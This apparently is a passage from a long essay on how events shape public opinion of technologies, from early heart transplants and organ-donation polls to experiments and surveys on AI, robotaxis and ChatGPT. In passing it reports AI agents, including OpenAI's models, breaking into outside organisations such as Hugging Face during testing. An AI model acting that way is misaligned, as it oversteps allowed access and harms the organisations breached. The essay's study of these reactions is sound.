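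Kidney transplants came before heart transplants and attracted much less attention. In 1954 surgeons in Boston moved a kidney from a healthy man to his identical twin, whose body did not reject it. Stickel's *Organ Transplantation in Medical and Legal Perspectives* reports that surgeons had done well over a thousand kidney transplants by December 1967. About 65–70% of kidneys from living relatives still worked after a year, compared with 30–40% of those from people who had just died. A patient whose new kidney failed could often go back to an artificial kidney machine, but a patient whose new heart failed would die.

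### Eighteen days in Cape Town

On 3 December 1967 the South African surgeon Christiaan Barnard gave Louis Washkansky, a 54-year-old grocer, the heart of a young woman who had been in a car accident. The heart worked, but the treatment that kept his body from rejecting it left him open to infection, and he died of pneumonia 18 days later (Markel, 2013, *How to save a dying heart*).

Five patients had received heart transplants by 27 January 1968, and only one was still alive. De Bakey, a leading heart surgeon in Houston, reported this count in *Human cardiac transplantation* (1968) and urged that only a few highly experienced teams continue. Specialists at Harvard also had doubts that month, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Specialists Question Transplant Surgery*.

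More than 150 reporters came to Stanford University that January to cover an operation by the surgeon Norman Shumway, and some tried to climb the hospital walls to see into the operating room, as Andreopoulos (2006) recalls in *Former news chief recalls the media hoopla*. The one survivor, a Cape Town dentist named Philip Blaiberg, went home and lived for 19 months while the press followed him closely. *The first human heart transplant and further advances in cardiac transplantation* credits Blaiberg, perhaps more than any other factor, with keeping optimism alive while most other patients died early. Newspaper readers therefore got a more favorable impression of the operation than surgeons did.

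### Where the 70% comes from

According to *Supplying Organs for Transplantation* (Dukeminier, 1970), 70% of Americans were willing to donate their organs in a Gallup poll taken in December 1967, and the *New York Times* printed the result on 17 January 1968. People therefore answered within four weeks of the Cape Town operation, some of them perhaps while Washkansky was still alive. Writers on organ donation often cite the poll but date it to 1968, as does *Encouraging Altruism* (Prottas, 1983), which took the figure from a 1979 paper.

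No earlier national poll on the question is known. The closest survey is *Body transplants and ethical values* (Knutson, 1968), which covers 305 public health graduate students questioned before November 1967. Most were content with existing practice and cautious about changing it. But 45% of them were doctors or nurses, so the survey can't substitute for an earlier national poll. The 70%, like Gallup's 60% for IVF, therefore can't show a change.

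Dukeminier also doubted the figure, because people are bad at predicting what they would do in a remote and frightening situation. Fewer than one in five Americans even left a will. Later surveys support this doubt. In Los Angeles in 1975, 77% of respondents favoured donation, but support was 21 points lower when the question named a specific organ. Only 36% said they would let doctors remove the kidneys of a dead relative who had never expressed a view. In a St Louis survey that year, the figure was 38%.

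The question about relatives matters most, because hospitals asked the family even when the dead person had signed a donor card. Hospitals seldom saw the card anyway, because police and hospital staff quickly removed accident victims' wallets.

### The rush, the halt and the revival

Surgeons worldwide did more than 100 heart transplants in the year after Barnard's first, according to *Heart Transplant Rejection*. *Heart Transplant* reports that 64 teams in 24 countries did 166 between 1968 and 1970, so only about 60 took place in 1969 and 1970 combined. The 1980s figures below are rounded American counts, and the last is from *Cardiac Transplantation*.

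| Period | Area | Heart transplants |
|---|---|---|
| 1968 | World | more than 100 |
| 1969 and 1970 together | World | about 60 |
| 1980 | United States | about 60 |
| 1984 | United States | about 350 |
| 1986 | United States | about 1,400 |
| 2016 | United States | 3,209 |

The early figures cover the whole world and the later ones a single country, so the table understates the revival.

The 64 teams averaged fewer than three operations each, so most had little chance to learn. The British surgeon Terence English says in *Sir Terence English*, published by Transplant and Life, that about 10% of the first 160 or so patients were alive two years later. By 1970 only ten centres were still doing the operation. During the 1970s the number was effectively four, according to *History of Heart Transplantation*.

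The revival is usually credited to ciclosporin, an anti-rejection drug that Stanford first used in heart patients in 1980. After American regulators approved it in 1983, the number of operations roughly doubled each year until 1986. Brazil resumed heart transplants in June 1984 after a gap of 16 years, according to *A Pioneer of Cardiothoracic Surgery*. But the few remaining centres had already improved their results in the 1970s, partly by taking small samples of heart tissue to detect rejection early. English restarted the British programme in 1979, before ciclosporin reached heart patients. His first successful transplant patient, Keith Castle, lived for five more years, according to the British Heart Foundation's *Celebrating 40 years of successful UK heart transplants*.

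### Who withdrew, the public or the profession?

Most of the evidence suggests that the medical profession, rather than patients, held back heart transplants. In 1970 the American Medical Association recommended a moratorium, and in Britain the government's Chief Medical Officer imposed one. Patients had continued to seek the operation. Within a year of the first heart transplant, 35 people were waiting for hearts in two Houston hospitals alone, according to Dukeminier.

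Americans also did not become less willing to donate. In Texas surveys, the share of people who favoured donation rose from 69% in 1969 to 78% in 1974, when heart transplants had almost stopped. Prottas was unsure whether these surveys were a valid measure, but the growth in kidney transplants supports them. American surgeons did about 300 a year in 1967 and slightly over 4,000 a year by the early 1980s, and more than 70% of those kidneys came from people who had died. Federal payment for kidney treatment, which Congress approved in 1972, made much of that growth possible. Even so, if the deaths of heart patients had turned families against donation, they would probably have refused to donate kidneys too.

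Some evidence points the other way. Science News' *50 years ago, doctors lamented a dearth of organ donors* (2019) reprints a March 1969 report that donor hearts were scarce. Families may have been refusing, but more patients were also waiting, and surgeons feared prosecution for taking a beating heart from a brain-dead donor. The BBC's *The operation that took medicine into the media age* lists publicity about the operations among the causes of the British moratorium, so doctors may have been responding partly to public criticism. No known poll from 1969 or 1970 asked whether heart transplants should continue.

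Doctors were also warier than the public about living donors. *Altruism in Disrepute* (1971) reported that doctors suspected relatives who offered a kidney of acting under family pressure, and strangers of being mentally ill. Almost all transplant centres refused strangers. But a substantial share of the public, especially the young and well educated, thought it reasonable to donate to a stranger and might have volunteered.

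The doctors had medical reasons too. Stickel put the immediate risk to a donor at roughly one in a thousand, and a kidney from an unrelated living person did no better than one from a dead person. Results with unrelated donors later improved, but the difference in attitudes remained. *Public attitudes toward kidney donation by friends and altruistic strangers* reports a Gallup survey of 1,009 Americans, done about thirty years after *Altruism in Disrepute*, in which over 90% accepted kidney donation by close friends and 80% by strangers. Most transplant centres had come to accept friends as donors but still opposed using strangers.

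### Japan's thirty years without a heart transplant

On 8 August 1968 the surgeon Juro Wada performed Japan's first heart transplant, at Sapporo Medical University. The donor was a 21-year-old student who had drowned, and the patient was an 18-year-old with diseased heart valves. The press celebrated the operation, as it had celebrated Barnard's. The patient died after 83 days, and other doctors then questioned whether the student had really been dead and whether the patient had needed a new heart. Critics filed a criminal complaint accusing Wada of murder. Prosecutors dropped the case in 1970 for lack of evidence, which left the suspicion unresolved.

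Japan's next heart transplant took place in February 1999, after a 1997 law had allowed surgeons to take organs from brain-dead donors. Japan therefore missed the revival of the 1980s, and some patients went abroad for the operation. Japanese surgeons continued to transplant kidneys, mostly from living relatives, and from 1989 they also transplanted parts of livers from living donors. Unlike Wada, they avoided taking organs from brain-dead people whose hearts were still beating. They had good reason, because doctors at Tsukuba University who used a brain-dead donor in 1984 also faced a murder complaint.

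The Wada case is often blamed for all of this, but no known Japanese poll from before August 1968 shows what people thought of such donors. Some people would have objected to the idea of brain death whatever Wada had done, and polls in the 1980s and 1990s found the country divided. The case probably did harm mainly by making doctors cautious and giving opponents an example to cite. As late as 2021, a government survey found that about 40% of Japanese people would donate their organs after brain death, and only about 10% had recorded a decision.

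Public reluctance to support organ donation can fade. In the 1990s Danes were among the least willing Europeans, and Denmark was the last country in Europe to recognise brain death in law. *From motivation to acceptability* (Nordfalk, Olejaz and colleagues, 2016) reports that more recent Eurobarometer surveys place Danes among the most supportive.

### The *Panorama* programme

On 13 October 1980 the BBC's *Panorama* raised the same doubt in Britain as the Wada case, about whether organ donors were really dead. It showed American patients who had recovered after doctors had supposedly diagnosed brain death. British specialists replied that none of these patients would have met the British tests. The number of donors fell and, according to most medical accounts, took about 15 months to recover.

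This was much quicker than the recovery from the whooping cough and MMR scares, which took well over a decade. One possible reason is that donation depends on a few hundred hospital doctors, whom their professional bodies could reassure directly, while vaccination depends on millions of parents. The donor figures don't show whether doctors or families had hesitated, because a family can refuse only if a doctor asks, and some doctors may have preferred not to ask after the programme. The programme apparently didn't deter the government, which in 1981 began to pay part of the cost of heart transplants after previously refusing to fund them.

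### Approval and registration today

American support for organ donation has been between 90% and 95% in five national surveys since 1993. The latest is HRSA's *2025 National Survey of Organ Donation Attitudes and Practices* (2025). HRSA, the US agency that oversees transplants, surveyed 10,008 adults between September 2024 and February 2025 and found that 93% supported donation but only 53% had signed up as donors.

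Registration and donation have both risen while approval stayed the same, so a poll on approval would not have predicted either rise. American City & County's *U.S. Public Is Taking Action to Support Organ Donation* reports that 28% of Americans had given permission on a driving licence or donor card in 1993, and 53% had by 2005. Registration seems not to have risen since then, but the number of organ donors grew by 87% between 2015 and 2024, as hospitals became able to use organs from more kinds of donor, including people whose hearts had stopped.

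Of the 46% in the HRSA survey who had not signed up, 47% still wanted their organs donated, which is about 22% of all adults. Adding them to the 53% who had registered gives 75%, only a little above the 70% of December 1967. The questions differ, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no clear sign of a large change in personal willingness.

Willingness to donate a relative's organs may have changed more. In the HRSA survey, 69% of respondents said they would do so without knowing the relative's wishes, compared with 36% and 38% in the 1975 surveys. Those earlier surveys were local and about kidneys, which may explain part of the difference.

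Some people still do not register as organ donors because they distrust doctors. Among those who wanted to donate but had not registered, 16% gave as a reason their fear that doctors would not treat them in an emergency. More people cited health problems (30%) or a need for more information (21%).

England has a similar gap. Between 2015 and 2022, about 80% of people supported organ donation in principle, while 56% were willing to donate some or all of their own organs, according to *Subgroup differences in public attitudes, preferences and self-reported behaviour*. Support hardly changed when England began to presume consent in 2020.

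### Pig organs

In January 2022 surgeons at the University of Maryland gave David Bennett, 57, the heart of a genetically modified pig. He lived for two months, longer than Washkansky. Surgeons began transplanting pig kidneys into living patients in 2024, and one American kept his for 271 days before doctors removed it in October 2025. Like the first heart transplant, these operations had mixed results.

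Unusually, a national poll preceded the demonstration. In 2018 Pew found that 57% of Americans thought it appropriate to genetically engineer animals to grow organs or tissues for transplant patients, while 41% thought this took technology too far. No known poll has repeated the question since Bennett's operation, so the effect of the first pig transplants on public opinion is unknown, though it would be easy to measure.

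Surgeons have adopted pig organs more slowly than they adopted human hearts. Fewer than ten living patients in the United States received pig hearts or kidneys in the three years after Bennett's operation, whereas more than 100 people received human hearts in the year after Washkansky's. American regulators approved the early pig-organ cases one by one, for patients with few or no other options, such as Bennett, who had been too ill to qualify for a human heart. Pew's respondents were mostly not facing that choice, and many of the 41% might decide differently if they were.

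## Experiments that show people an event

Donor counts and polls show what people did or thought after an event, but not what they would have done or thought that month without it. Even Germany's interrupted survey couldn't separate the effect of Fukushima from that of the government's change of policy. In a randomised experiment, a computer picks at random who reads about an event and who reads something unrelated. The two groups live through the same month and the same headlines, and on average they are alike in age, politics and earlier opinions. The effect of learning about the event is then a simple subtraction:

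effect = average answer of people who read about the event − average answer of people who didn't

Any difference larger than chance would produce comes from reading the article. But these experiments sacrifice realism, because reading an article at a researcher's request is very different from living through an accident.

### A Facebook scandal in four countries

In 2018 the public learned that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had used a Facebook app to get private information on as many as 87 million people. *In the Metaverse, Politicians Can Hear You Scream* (Culpepper, Lee and Shandler, 2026) tested whether news coverage of this scandal makes people want stricter rules for technology companies. The polling firm YouGov surveyed people in France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States in March 2023 and invited them back ten days later. The 72% who returned made up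 a sample of 3,986 people, about 1,000 from each country.

In the second survey, some participants read an article about the scandal, adapted from real coverage in their own country. The rest read a neutral article about a familiar retailer, such as Office Depot in the United States or Carrefour in France. Everyone then rated four statements on a five-point scale, including one that the government should regulate technology companies more even if that meant fewer inventions like the iPhone. The researchers had asked about politics and earlier attitudes in the first survey, so those questions couldn't affect how people read the article.

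Support for regulation rose in all four countries, including by 0.32 points in the United States and 0.10 in Britain. These increases are equivalent to about one in three American readers and one in ten British readers moving up one point. Culpepper and colleagues had expected no effect in the United States, because the big technology companies are American.

Participants' average rating of how important the regulation of technology companies was to them personally rose further, by 0.44 points across the four countries and by 0.55 in the United States and France. Participants also said they were more likely to protest, sign a petition, contact a politician or look for more information. That increase was clear in Germany and the United States but too small to distinguish from chance in France and Britain.

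People on the left and right reacted alike, possibly because the scandal had an obvious wrongdoer and no party defended it. In Braman and colleagues' nanotechnology experiment, by contrast, readers' opinions diverged according to their values. Among those who read about the scandal, strong support for regulation rose from 36% in the first survey to 50% in the second for centrists and conservatives, and from 53% to 63% for progressives. These are the most quotable figures, but they are weaker evidence because they compare the same readers before and after, without the control group.

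The scandal was also five years old, and newspapers in all four countries had covered it heavily, so for many participants the article was a reminder. Its effect suggests that any change in opinion the 2018 coverage caused had partly worn off. The article also mentioned that Facebook had escaped legal liability, and Culpepper and colleagues accept that some readers may have reacted to that.

### Anger

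Most explanations of how accidents change opinion, such as Slovic's idea of dread, concern fear. Culpepper and colleagues think anger matters more in a scandal, because angry people want somebody to correct an injustice. The article they showed participants raised anger by 1.58 points, far more than it raised anything else.

To estimate how much of the change in opinion came through anger, they used a method called mediation analysis. It first measures how much the article raised anger, then how strongly anger predicts each answer among people who read the same article. Multiplying the two gives the part that anger accounts for:

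effect through anger = effect of the article on anger × effect of anger on the answer

The effect through anger on support for regulation is 1.576 × 0.144, or 0.23 points. Culpepper and colleagues report that anger accounts for over 99% of the effect on support for regulation, salience and willingness to act. Their published figures for salience don't quite fit that, because 1.576 × 0.194 gives 0.31 points, or about 70% of the 0.44-point rise.

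A bigger difficulty is that the computer randomly assigned which article people read, but not how angry they became. People who became angrier may also have read more carefully or learned more, and either could have changed their answers. A better test would give two groups the same facts, one in an outraged tone and the other in a flat one.

Culpepper and colleagues found that the article raised support for regulation more among people who had started with little anger at technology companies (0.32 points) than among those who had started with a lot (0.13 points). The angrier group may have moved less because many of them already supported regulation. The result still fits the polls after Three Mile Island, in which the undecided share shrank while opposition grew.

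The evidence linking salience to willingness to act is weaker. Readers for whom the issue became more important had started with little intention to act, and Culpepper and colleagues suggest that scandals engage people who normally ignore politics. But answers fluctuate between surveys, so people who happen to give a low answer the first time tend to give a higher one the second time, whatever they read in between. Comparing these readers with similar people in the control group would show how much of the rise was due to the article.

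If anger matters, opinion should move further when people can blame somebody. The older cases are roughly consistent with this. Few Americans blamed Cutter for the delay to the polio vaccine, and parents' fear soon faded. But nobody measured anger at the time, so the link to anger is a guess.

### Good news and bad news about AI

Experiments on AI have mostly given people arguments about what the technology might do, which is a weaker test than showing them an event. One experiment, run in May 2024 with about 3,000 Americans, used mock news articles of about 400 words. One article promised better healthcare, safer streets and personalised teaching, another was pessimistic about the same subjects, and a control group read only a definition of AI. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) studied 2,142 Americans. Some read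 a short text, attributed to a scientist or a journalist, on either the energy AI could save or the energy it consumes, and a control group read neither. The first two rows below come from the 2024 experiment and the rest from Brodeur and colleagues. Every figure is a change relative to the control group.

| What people rated | Scale | After good news | After bad news |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's effect on jobs, health, safety, schools and quality of life | 1 to 7 | +0.40 | −0.80 |
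| Importance of federal regulation of AI | 1 to 7 | no clear change | +0.21 |
| AI's effect on the environment | −100 to 100 | +20.5 | −29.4 |
| AI's effect on humanity | −100 to 100 | no clear change | −10.5 |
| Support for environmental rules on AI companies | −100 to 100 | no clear change | +5.4 |
| Support for subsidising AI-controlled heating and cooling | −100 to 100 | +15.4 | −6.3 |
| Preference for an AI-enabled thermostat | −100 to 100 | +11.2 | no clear change |
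| Intention to use AI in future | −100 to 100 | no clear change | −9.3 |

Bad news changed beliefs about AI more than good news did, as Slovic's asymmetry principle predicts. But good news had a larger effect on responses about subsidies and thermostats, perhaps because the optimistic text was about energy use in buildings and the pessimistic one was about AI in general. A text's effect depends on its content, so neither experiment can show that bad news inherently has more effect than good news.

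The pessimistic texts also shifted beliefs about AI's effects much more than support for regulation, by 13% to 15% of the length of the scale compared with about 3%. A newspaper could report either figure as the effect of bad news on "opinion of AI". Support for regulation was already fairly high, at 42 on Brodeur and colleagues' scale, so it had less room to increase.

Brodeur and colleagues found that it made almost no difference whether a scientist or a journalist delivered the message. They also found that people felt less informed about AI and the environment after reading any of the texts, by 4 to 5 points on a scale of 0 to 100. Many had probably never thought about the subject, in which case the texts created opinions more than they changed them.

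The length of the message matters too. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) tested single sentences. Support for developing AI was 58% among people who saw no sentence, 59% after an optimistic one and 55% after one warning that AI could end humanity. A 400-word article had a much larger effect, but partly because the researchers removed anyone who spent under 30 seconds on it. The control group had no article, so it still included both patient and impatient readers, which weakens the random assignment.

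### Which harms move people

Concrete harms seem to matter more to people than predictions of catastrophe. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 Americans and Britons. Each participant read five headlines on one topic, which was AI escaping human control, present problems such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits. A control group read none. Headlines about catastrophe made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They didn't consistently change how people rated present harms. In every group, participants thought present harms were more likely than catastrophe.

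Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, studied which warnings would make people act. In October 2025 they showed 1,063 Americans four messages at a time from a set of 18 and asked which was most compelling and which was least. Each person did this 15 times. Messages about jobs and children ranked highest, and those about human extinction ranked lowest.

The method ranks messages but has no control group, so even the top-ranked message might not persuade anyone to sign a petition. Trippenbach and colleagues also found that people who worried about their jobs rarely connected that worry with politics and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

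Web searches provide one piece of evidence from outside the questionnaire. People in the United States and elsewhere hardly searched for "AI regulation" during three years of expert warnings, but searches rose in late August 2025, when newspapers reported on teenagers who had killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots. The timing suggests that an event prompted searches when the warnings had not, although search counts don't measure what people thought.

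### A real AI incident

*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes the closest thing to an experiment on a real AI incident, a pair of focus-group rounds in the summer of 2026. It comes from Engagious, a consultancy that tests political messages, in this case ones favouring safety rules for AI. Participants turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened. In late July, conservative and liberal groups heard that they should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not.

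In August Engagious replaced the warnings with an account of how OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. Many participants were horrified, and Engagious concluded that a danger they had dismissed as science fiction now seemed plausible. Participants also began to mention films such as *Terminator*, though the new script also referred to Hollywood.

Engagious did not assign people to the scripts at random, and it published no scores. The August groups had different people in them, and the script had changed in other ways, such as dropping the claim that AI makes people dumber. So the result is a good reason to run a proper experiment, but it is not a measurement. It agrees with Slovic's idea of signal value and with Manoli and colleagues' experiments on misconduct by an invented AI.

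Participants already supported the proposed rules in July, whether or not they feared a catastrophe. The Hugging Face story therefore seems to have changed people's reasons for wanting the rules more than their level of support. A poll that measured only support for regulation could have missed this change.

### Trying the technology

Reading about a technology may affect people differently from using it, and studies of use less often assign participants at random. Even when researchers measure attitudes before and after a trial, the design may not isolate the trial's effect. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) is an example.

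In these experiments, people stated their trust in AI, talked for at least three exchanges with a chatbot that tried to change their minds on some topic, and then stated their trust again. A computer randomly chose who saw a warning beforehand, but everyone had the conversation. The experiments can therefore show what the warning did, but not how the conversation affected trust, because nobody answered the same questions twice without talking to the chatbot. People's answers can drift between two measurements anyway, as Daamen and colleagues found.

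A study of passengers before and after their first ride in a self-driving car would have the same problem unless some volunteers were randomly chosen not to ride. Schmidt and colleagues did test the chatbot conversation itself, and it did not change people's view of AI as a whole. The effects of reading seem to spread further, since Brodeur and colleagues' optimistic text about energy use in buildings made people more willing to pay for an unrelated product, a chatbot subscription. If this difference is real, a familiar product may change the reputation of AI in general less than a striking news story does. But the two experiments differed in so many ways that this is only a possibility.

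### From readers to the public

In an experiment, everyone in the treated group sees the article, whereas real news reaches only some people. The change in national opinion is roughly the effect on those who hear the news multiplied by the share who hear it. Suppose an incident turns 15 of every 100 people who learn of it against AI, but only a fifth of the public learns of it. National opposition then rises by 3 points, which is too small a change to distinguish from chance with two polls of 1,000 people. Most people in Engagious' focus groups had not heard of the Hugging Face incident, although by August it had been public for more than three weeks. By contrast, nearly all Americans had heard of Louise Brown within two weeks of her birth.

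This may explain why the experiments produce large effects while national polls on AI move slowly. The share of Americans who thought AI was having a negative impact on society rose only from 36% in August 2026 to 39% in September (Lange, 2026, *Three out of four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*). Experiments may also understate the effect of a major event, because most participants read one article once, while Americans in 1979 heard about Three Mile Island for weeks from television, neighbours and politicians.

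The clearest difference between the historical polls and these experiments is that only the polls show whether changes in attitude last. Participants in the experiments answered within minutes of reading, so their results correspond to the first polls after an accident. Later polls on nuclear power showed that such shifts can fade. YouGov could have questioned Culpepper and colleagues' participants a third time, six months later, to measure how much of the increase in support for regulation remained.

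Participants also heard only one side, whereas in real disputes companies and governments respond. Engagious did test an optimistic script against its pro-safety one, and people disbelieved many of the optimistic script's promises about health, food and the economy. But the same consultancy wrote both scripts, and an AI company with its own advertising budget might well have written a more persuasive optimistic one.

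## Polls on AI from 2021 to 2026

National polls cover real events, which experiments on AI news do not, but they lack the experiments' control group. Polls on AI are also harder to interpret because the public did not first encounter the technology on a single day. Americans have encountered it as self-driving cars, as a chatbot that anyone could try from November 2022, and, since July 2026, as software agents that broke into outside organisations while their developers were testing them. Pollsters have repeated some questions across all three, but seldom the most useful ones.

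### The death in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, a car that Uber was testing in self-driving mode hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. This was the first time a self-driving car had killed a pedestrian. The motoring association AAA had already been asking American drivers whether they would be afraid to ride in a fully self-driving vehicle, and it asked again a few weeks later.

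| AAA survey | Afraid to ride | Recent event |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2017 | 78% | |
| December 2017 | 63% | |
| April 2018 | 73% | Death in Tempe, March 2018 |
| Early 2019 | 71% | |
| 2022 | 55% | |
| 2023 | 68% | |
| January 2024 | 66% | Cruise accident, October 2023 |
| January 2025 | about 60% | |

*Consumer Trust in Self-Driving Car Technology Has Made a Sudden U-Turn* (Korosec, 2018) reports that the share of drivers afraid of self-driving cars rose by 10 points between December 2017 and April 2018, from 63% to 73%. If AAA interviewed about 1,000 drivers each time, chance alone would rarely produce a change of more than 4 points. Among millennials, the share rose from 49% to 64%. Early in 2019, 71% of drivers were still afraid, according to AASHTO Journal's *AAA Survey*, so 8 of the 10 points remained. A larger share of the increase persisted than in the nuclear polls nine months after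 Three Mile Island.

But this result depends on starting in December 2017. *Majority of Americans Fear Riding in Self-Driving Cars, Poll Finds* (Gajanan, 2017) reported that 78% were afraid early that year, the same share as the year before. Compared with that figure, fear was 5 points lower after Herzberg's death. Fortune (2018) described the improvement during 2017 as 20 million more drivers willing to trust a self-driving car. Perhaps drivers were steadily losing their fear until the accident. Or perhaps December's 63% was unusually low, and some of the April rise was a return to normal. AAA's surveys were too far apart to show which.

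### The Cruise accident and the national polls

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. She survived with serious injuries. California suspended Cruise's driverless permit later that month.

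National opinion on self-driving vehicles hardly changed. According to Carey, in *AAA*, 66% of drivers were afraid of them in January 2024, down from 68% a year earlier, and 25% were unsure. JD Power's *Confidence in Self-Driving Vehicles Remains Stalled* (2026) puts the survey company's confidence index, which runs from 0 to 100, at 37 in 2023 and 39 in both 2024 and 2026.

The largest rise in AAA's series came before the Cruise accident. Fear of self-driving vehicles rose from 55% in 2022 to 68% in 2023, according to Telematics Wire's *Most Americans remain skeptical of autonomous vehicles*. No event as prominent as the Tempe death explains the increase. AAA attributed it to well-publicised incidents involving existing vehicle technology. That may be right, but a pollster could find a similar explanation for any rise.

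Slovic's idea of signal value would predict a smaller reaction to the Cruise crash than to the Tempe crash, because people had already learned that a self-driving car could kill. Simpler explanations for a smaller reaction are that the Cruise pedestrian lived, a human driver caused the first collision, and many people outside California may never have heard of the crash. No known poll measured how many people had heard of it.

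AAA's long-term trend is also hard to interpret because its method changed. It conducted the 2019 survey by telephone, but by 2024 most people answered online, where "unsure" is an easy choice. The share who were unsure rose from 7% in April 2018 to 25% in January 2024. Over the same period, the share who were afraid of self-driving vehicles fell from 73% to 66%, but the share who would trust them also fell, from 20% to 9%. *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists* (Puma, 2025) reports that 13% would trust them a year later, a rise barely larger than chance would produce.

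Other recurring national surveys suggest that people have learned more about self-driving cars without coming to trust them. JD Power found that 58% of vehicle owners could correctly identify full automation in 2026, up from 43% in 2024, while its confidence index did not change. In Gallup polls that UPI reported, the share who expected driverless cars to be common within five years rose from 19% in 2018 to 31% in October 2025, but the share who thought them the safest option fell from 18% to 13%. The AAA Foundation, AAA's research arm, runs a separate annual survey of drivers who know something about automation. Its *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026) reports that these drivers became more comfortable with driverless trains and subways over those years, but less comfortable with robotaxis and driverless private cars.

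By contrast, the share of Americans who were very or somewhat enthusiastic about the development of driverless cars rose from 25% in September 2025 to 32% in May 2026, according to YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2025) and *Driverless Cars* (2026). YouGov asked the same question both times, and the rise is larger than sampling error would explain, though the respondents came from an opt-in panel.

### Cities with robotaxis

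In February 2026, only 5% of Americans said they had ridden in a driverless car, and 71% said they would be uncomfortable riding in one (Bishop, 2026, *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car*). If familiarity affects attitudes, the effect should appear first in the few cities where Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, carries passengers.

The best evidence comes from San Francisco, where a pollster asked the same question twice. GrowSF's *Autonomous Vehicle Support* (2025) reports that 44% of the city's voters supported driverless passenger service in September 2023 and 51% opposed it. In July 2025, 67% supported it and 29% opposed it. The Cruise accident, the city's worst involving a robotaxi, happened just after the first poll, and almost two years of Waymo rides followed before the second. Even allowing for the margin of error, the shift is one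 of the largest in favour of a technology in any trend series described so far.

GrowSF campaigns in San Francisco politics and welcomed the result, but its question was neutral. Its explanations are less well supported. GrowSF's *Everybody loves Waymo* (2025) attributes some of the earlier scepticism to incidents involving Cruise. The October accident can't be one of them, because it happened after the 2023 poll, though smaller incidents earlier that year may have contributed. Cruise's departure may also account for part of the rise, because by 2025 voters were mostly judging the better of the two companies. Each poll used a different sample, so the polls don't support GrowSF's statement that Waymo's performance won over its most vocal critics.

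A *San Francisco Chronicle* poll of 1,077 registered voters in 2026, republished by Mass Transit, found that 42% called self-driving cars a good thing, 18% reacted negatively and 39% had mixed feelings. Support was lower than in the GrowSF poll, which offered no middle answer, but among people who took a side, 70% were favourable in both polls. In the Chronicle poll, self-described progressives were slightly more negative than positive, at 30% to 25%, while moderates favoured the cars by 54% to 10%.

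Elsewhere, researchers have had to compare different places at one time. Kothari's *Americans Are Warming Up To Robotaxis* reports a survey of more than 3,000 Americans in which 52% of people in areas that Waymo serves thought robotaxis should be legal, compared with 34% in other areas. Among parents, 30% in Waymo's areas would let their children ride in one, compared with 12% in other areas. Kothari calls this "seeing is believing", which may be right, but Waymo chose those cities and had reason to prefer places with welcoming officials and residents who like new technology. The same research project surveyed 500 people in New York, where Waymo had not begun a public service, and found that 32% were interested in riding, according to City & State's *Poll* (2026). Without an earlier poll in San Francisco or Phoenix, we can't tell whether people there began at about the same level.

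Los Angeles shows that the arrival of robotaxis does not guarantee public approval. USC Schaeffer Center's *Rise of the Machines* (2026) found that only 5% of the county's residents had used a robotaxi in the past year, and 9% rated robotaxis safe from accidents, the lowest figure for any kind of transport. Ratings for other vehicles were also low. Only 27% of residents called private cars safe, and 12% said the same of ordinary ride-hailing, a figure close enough to that for robotaxis that the difference could be due to chance. Among women, 21% felt safe from harassment in a robotaxi, compared with 13% with a human driver. Gaskell thought this sort of benefit to the user was a precondition for support.

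Bishop reports that 40% of people who have ridden in a driverless car would be extremely or very comfortable riding in one, compared with 5% of everyone else. Since nervous people don't hail robotaxis, much of that gap must have existed before the ride. Waymo planned to enter 11 more cities in 2026. Polling people in those cities and in similar ones before the cars arrived, and again a year later, could separate the effect of the cars from the effect of Waymo's choice of cities.

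Public approval of a technology and demand for rules on it can rise together. In a June 2026 poll, Texans supported self-driving vehicles but also wanted stronger safety standards and more accountability from the companies (Ardary, 2026, *Poll*).

### ChatGPT and the jump in concern

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Pew had asked a year earlier whether the increased use of AI in daily life made people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally concerned and excited, and it has repeated the question every year since.

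| Pew survey | More concerned | More excited |
|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 18% |
| December 2022 | 38% | 15% |
| August 2023 | 52% | 10% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 11% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 10% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 9% |

The whole rise in concern happened between December 2022 and August 2023. Pew surveyed more than 10,000 people both times, so the 14-point change is far outside the margin of error. The December survey took place about two weeks after ChatGPT's release, too soon for most people to have formed a view of it. Most of the increase in concern was matched by a fall in the share of people who said they were equally concerned and excited, from 46% to 36%.

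Pew changed its wording after 2021, so comparisons with that year call for some caution. But the wording has stayed the same since then, and concern has been high in four surveys in a row.

The sharpest rise in concern in the series followed ChatGPT, even though ChatGPT was a successful demonstration. One explanation is that the success itself alarmed people. A program that could write an essay suggested that other programs might soon do a person's job, and for people who had little else to judge AI by, it was a signal in Slovic's sense. Another is that most people heard about ChatGPT without using it. Only 18% of American adults had used it by the summer of 2023, according to Pew. That spring, thousands of researchers and executives signed a letter asking for a pause in AI development, and in May the heads of the leading companies warned that AI might cause human extinction. Pew's polls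 can't separate the effect of the chatbot from that of the warnings, because both came between the same two surveys.

Later polls are harder to explain with the familiarity theory. By June 2025, 34% of adults had used ChatGPT, nearly twice the 2023 share, and concern stood at 50%. Tangermann (2026), in *The AI Industry Has Fumbled Its Public Image*, takes the rise in concern from 37% to 52% to mean that "the more people see of AI, the less they trust it". The dates don't support that either, because concern rose while most people had seen very little of AI and then stayed level for three years while they saw much more.

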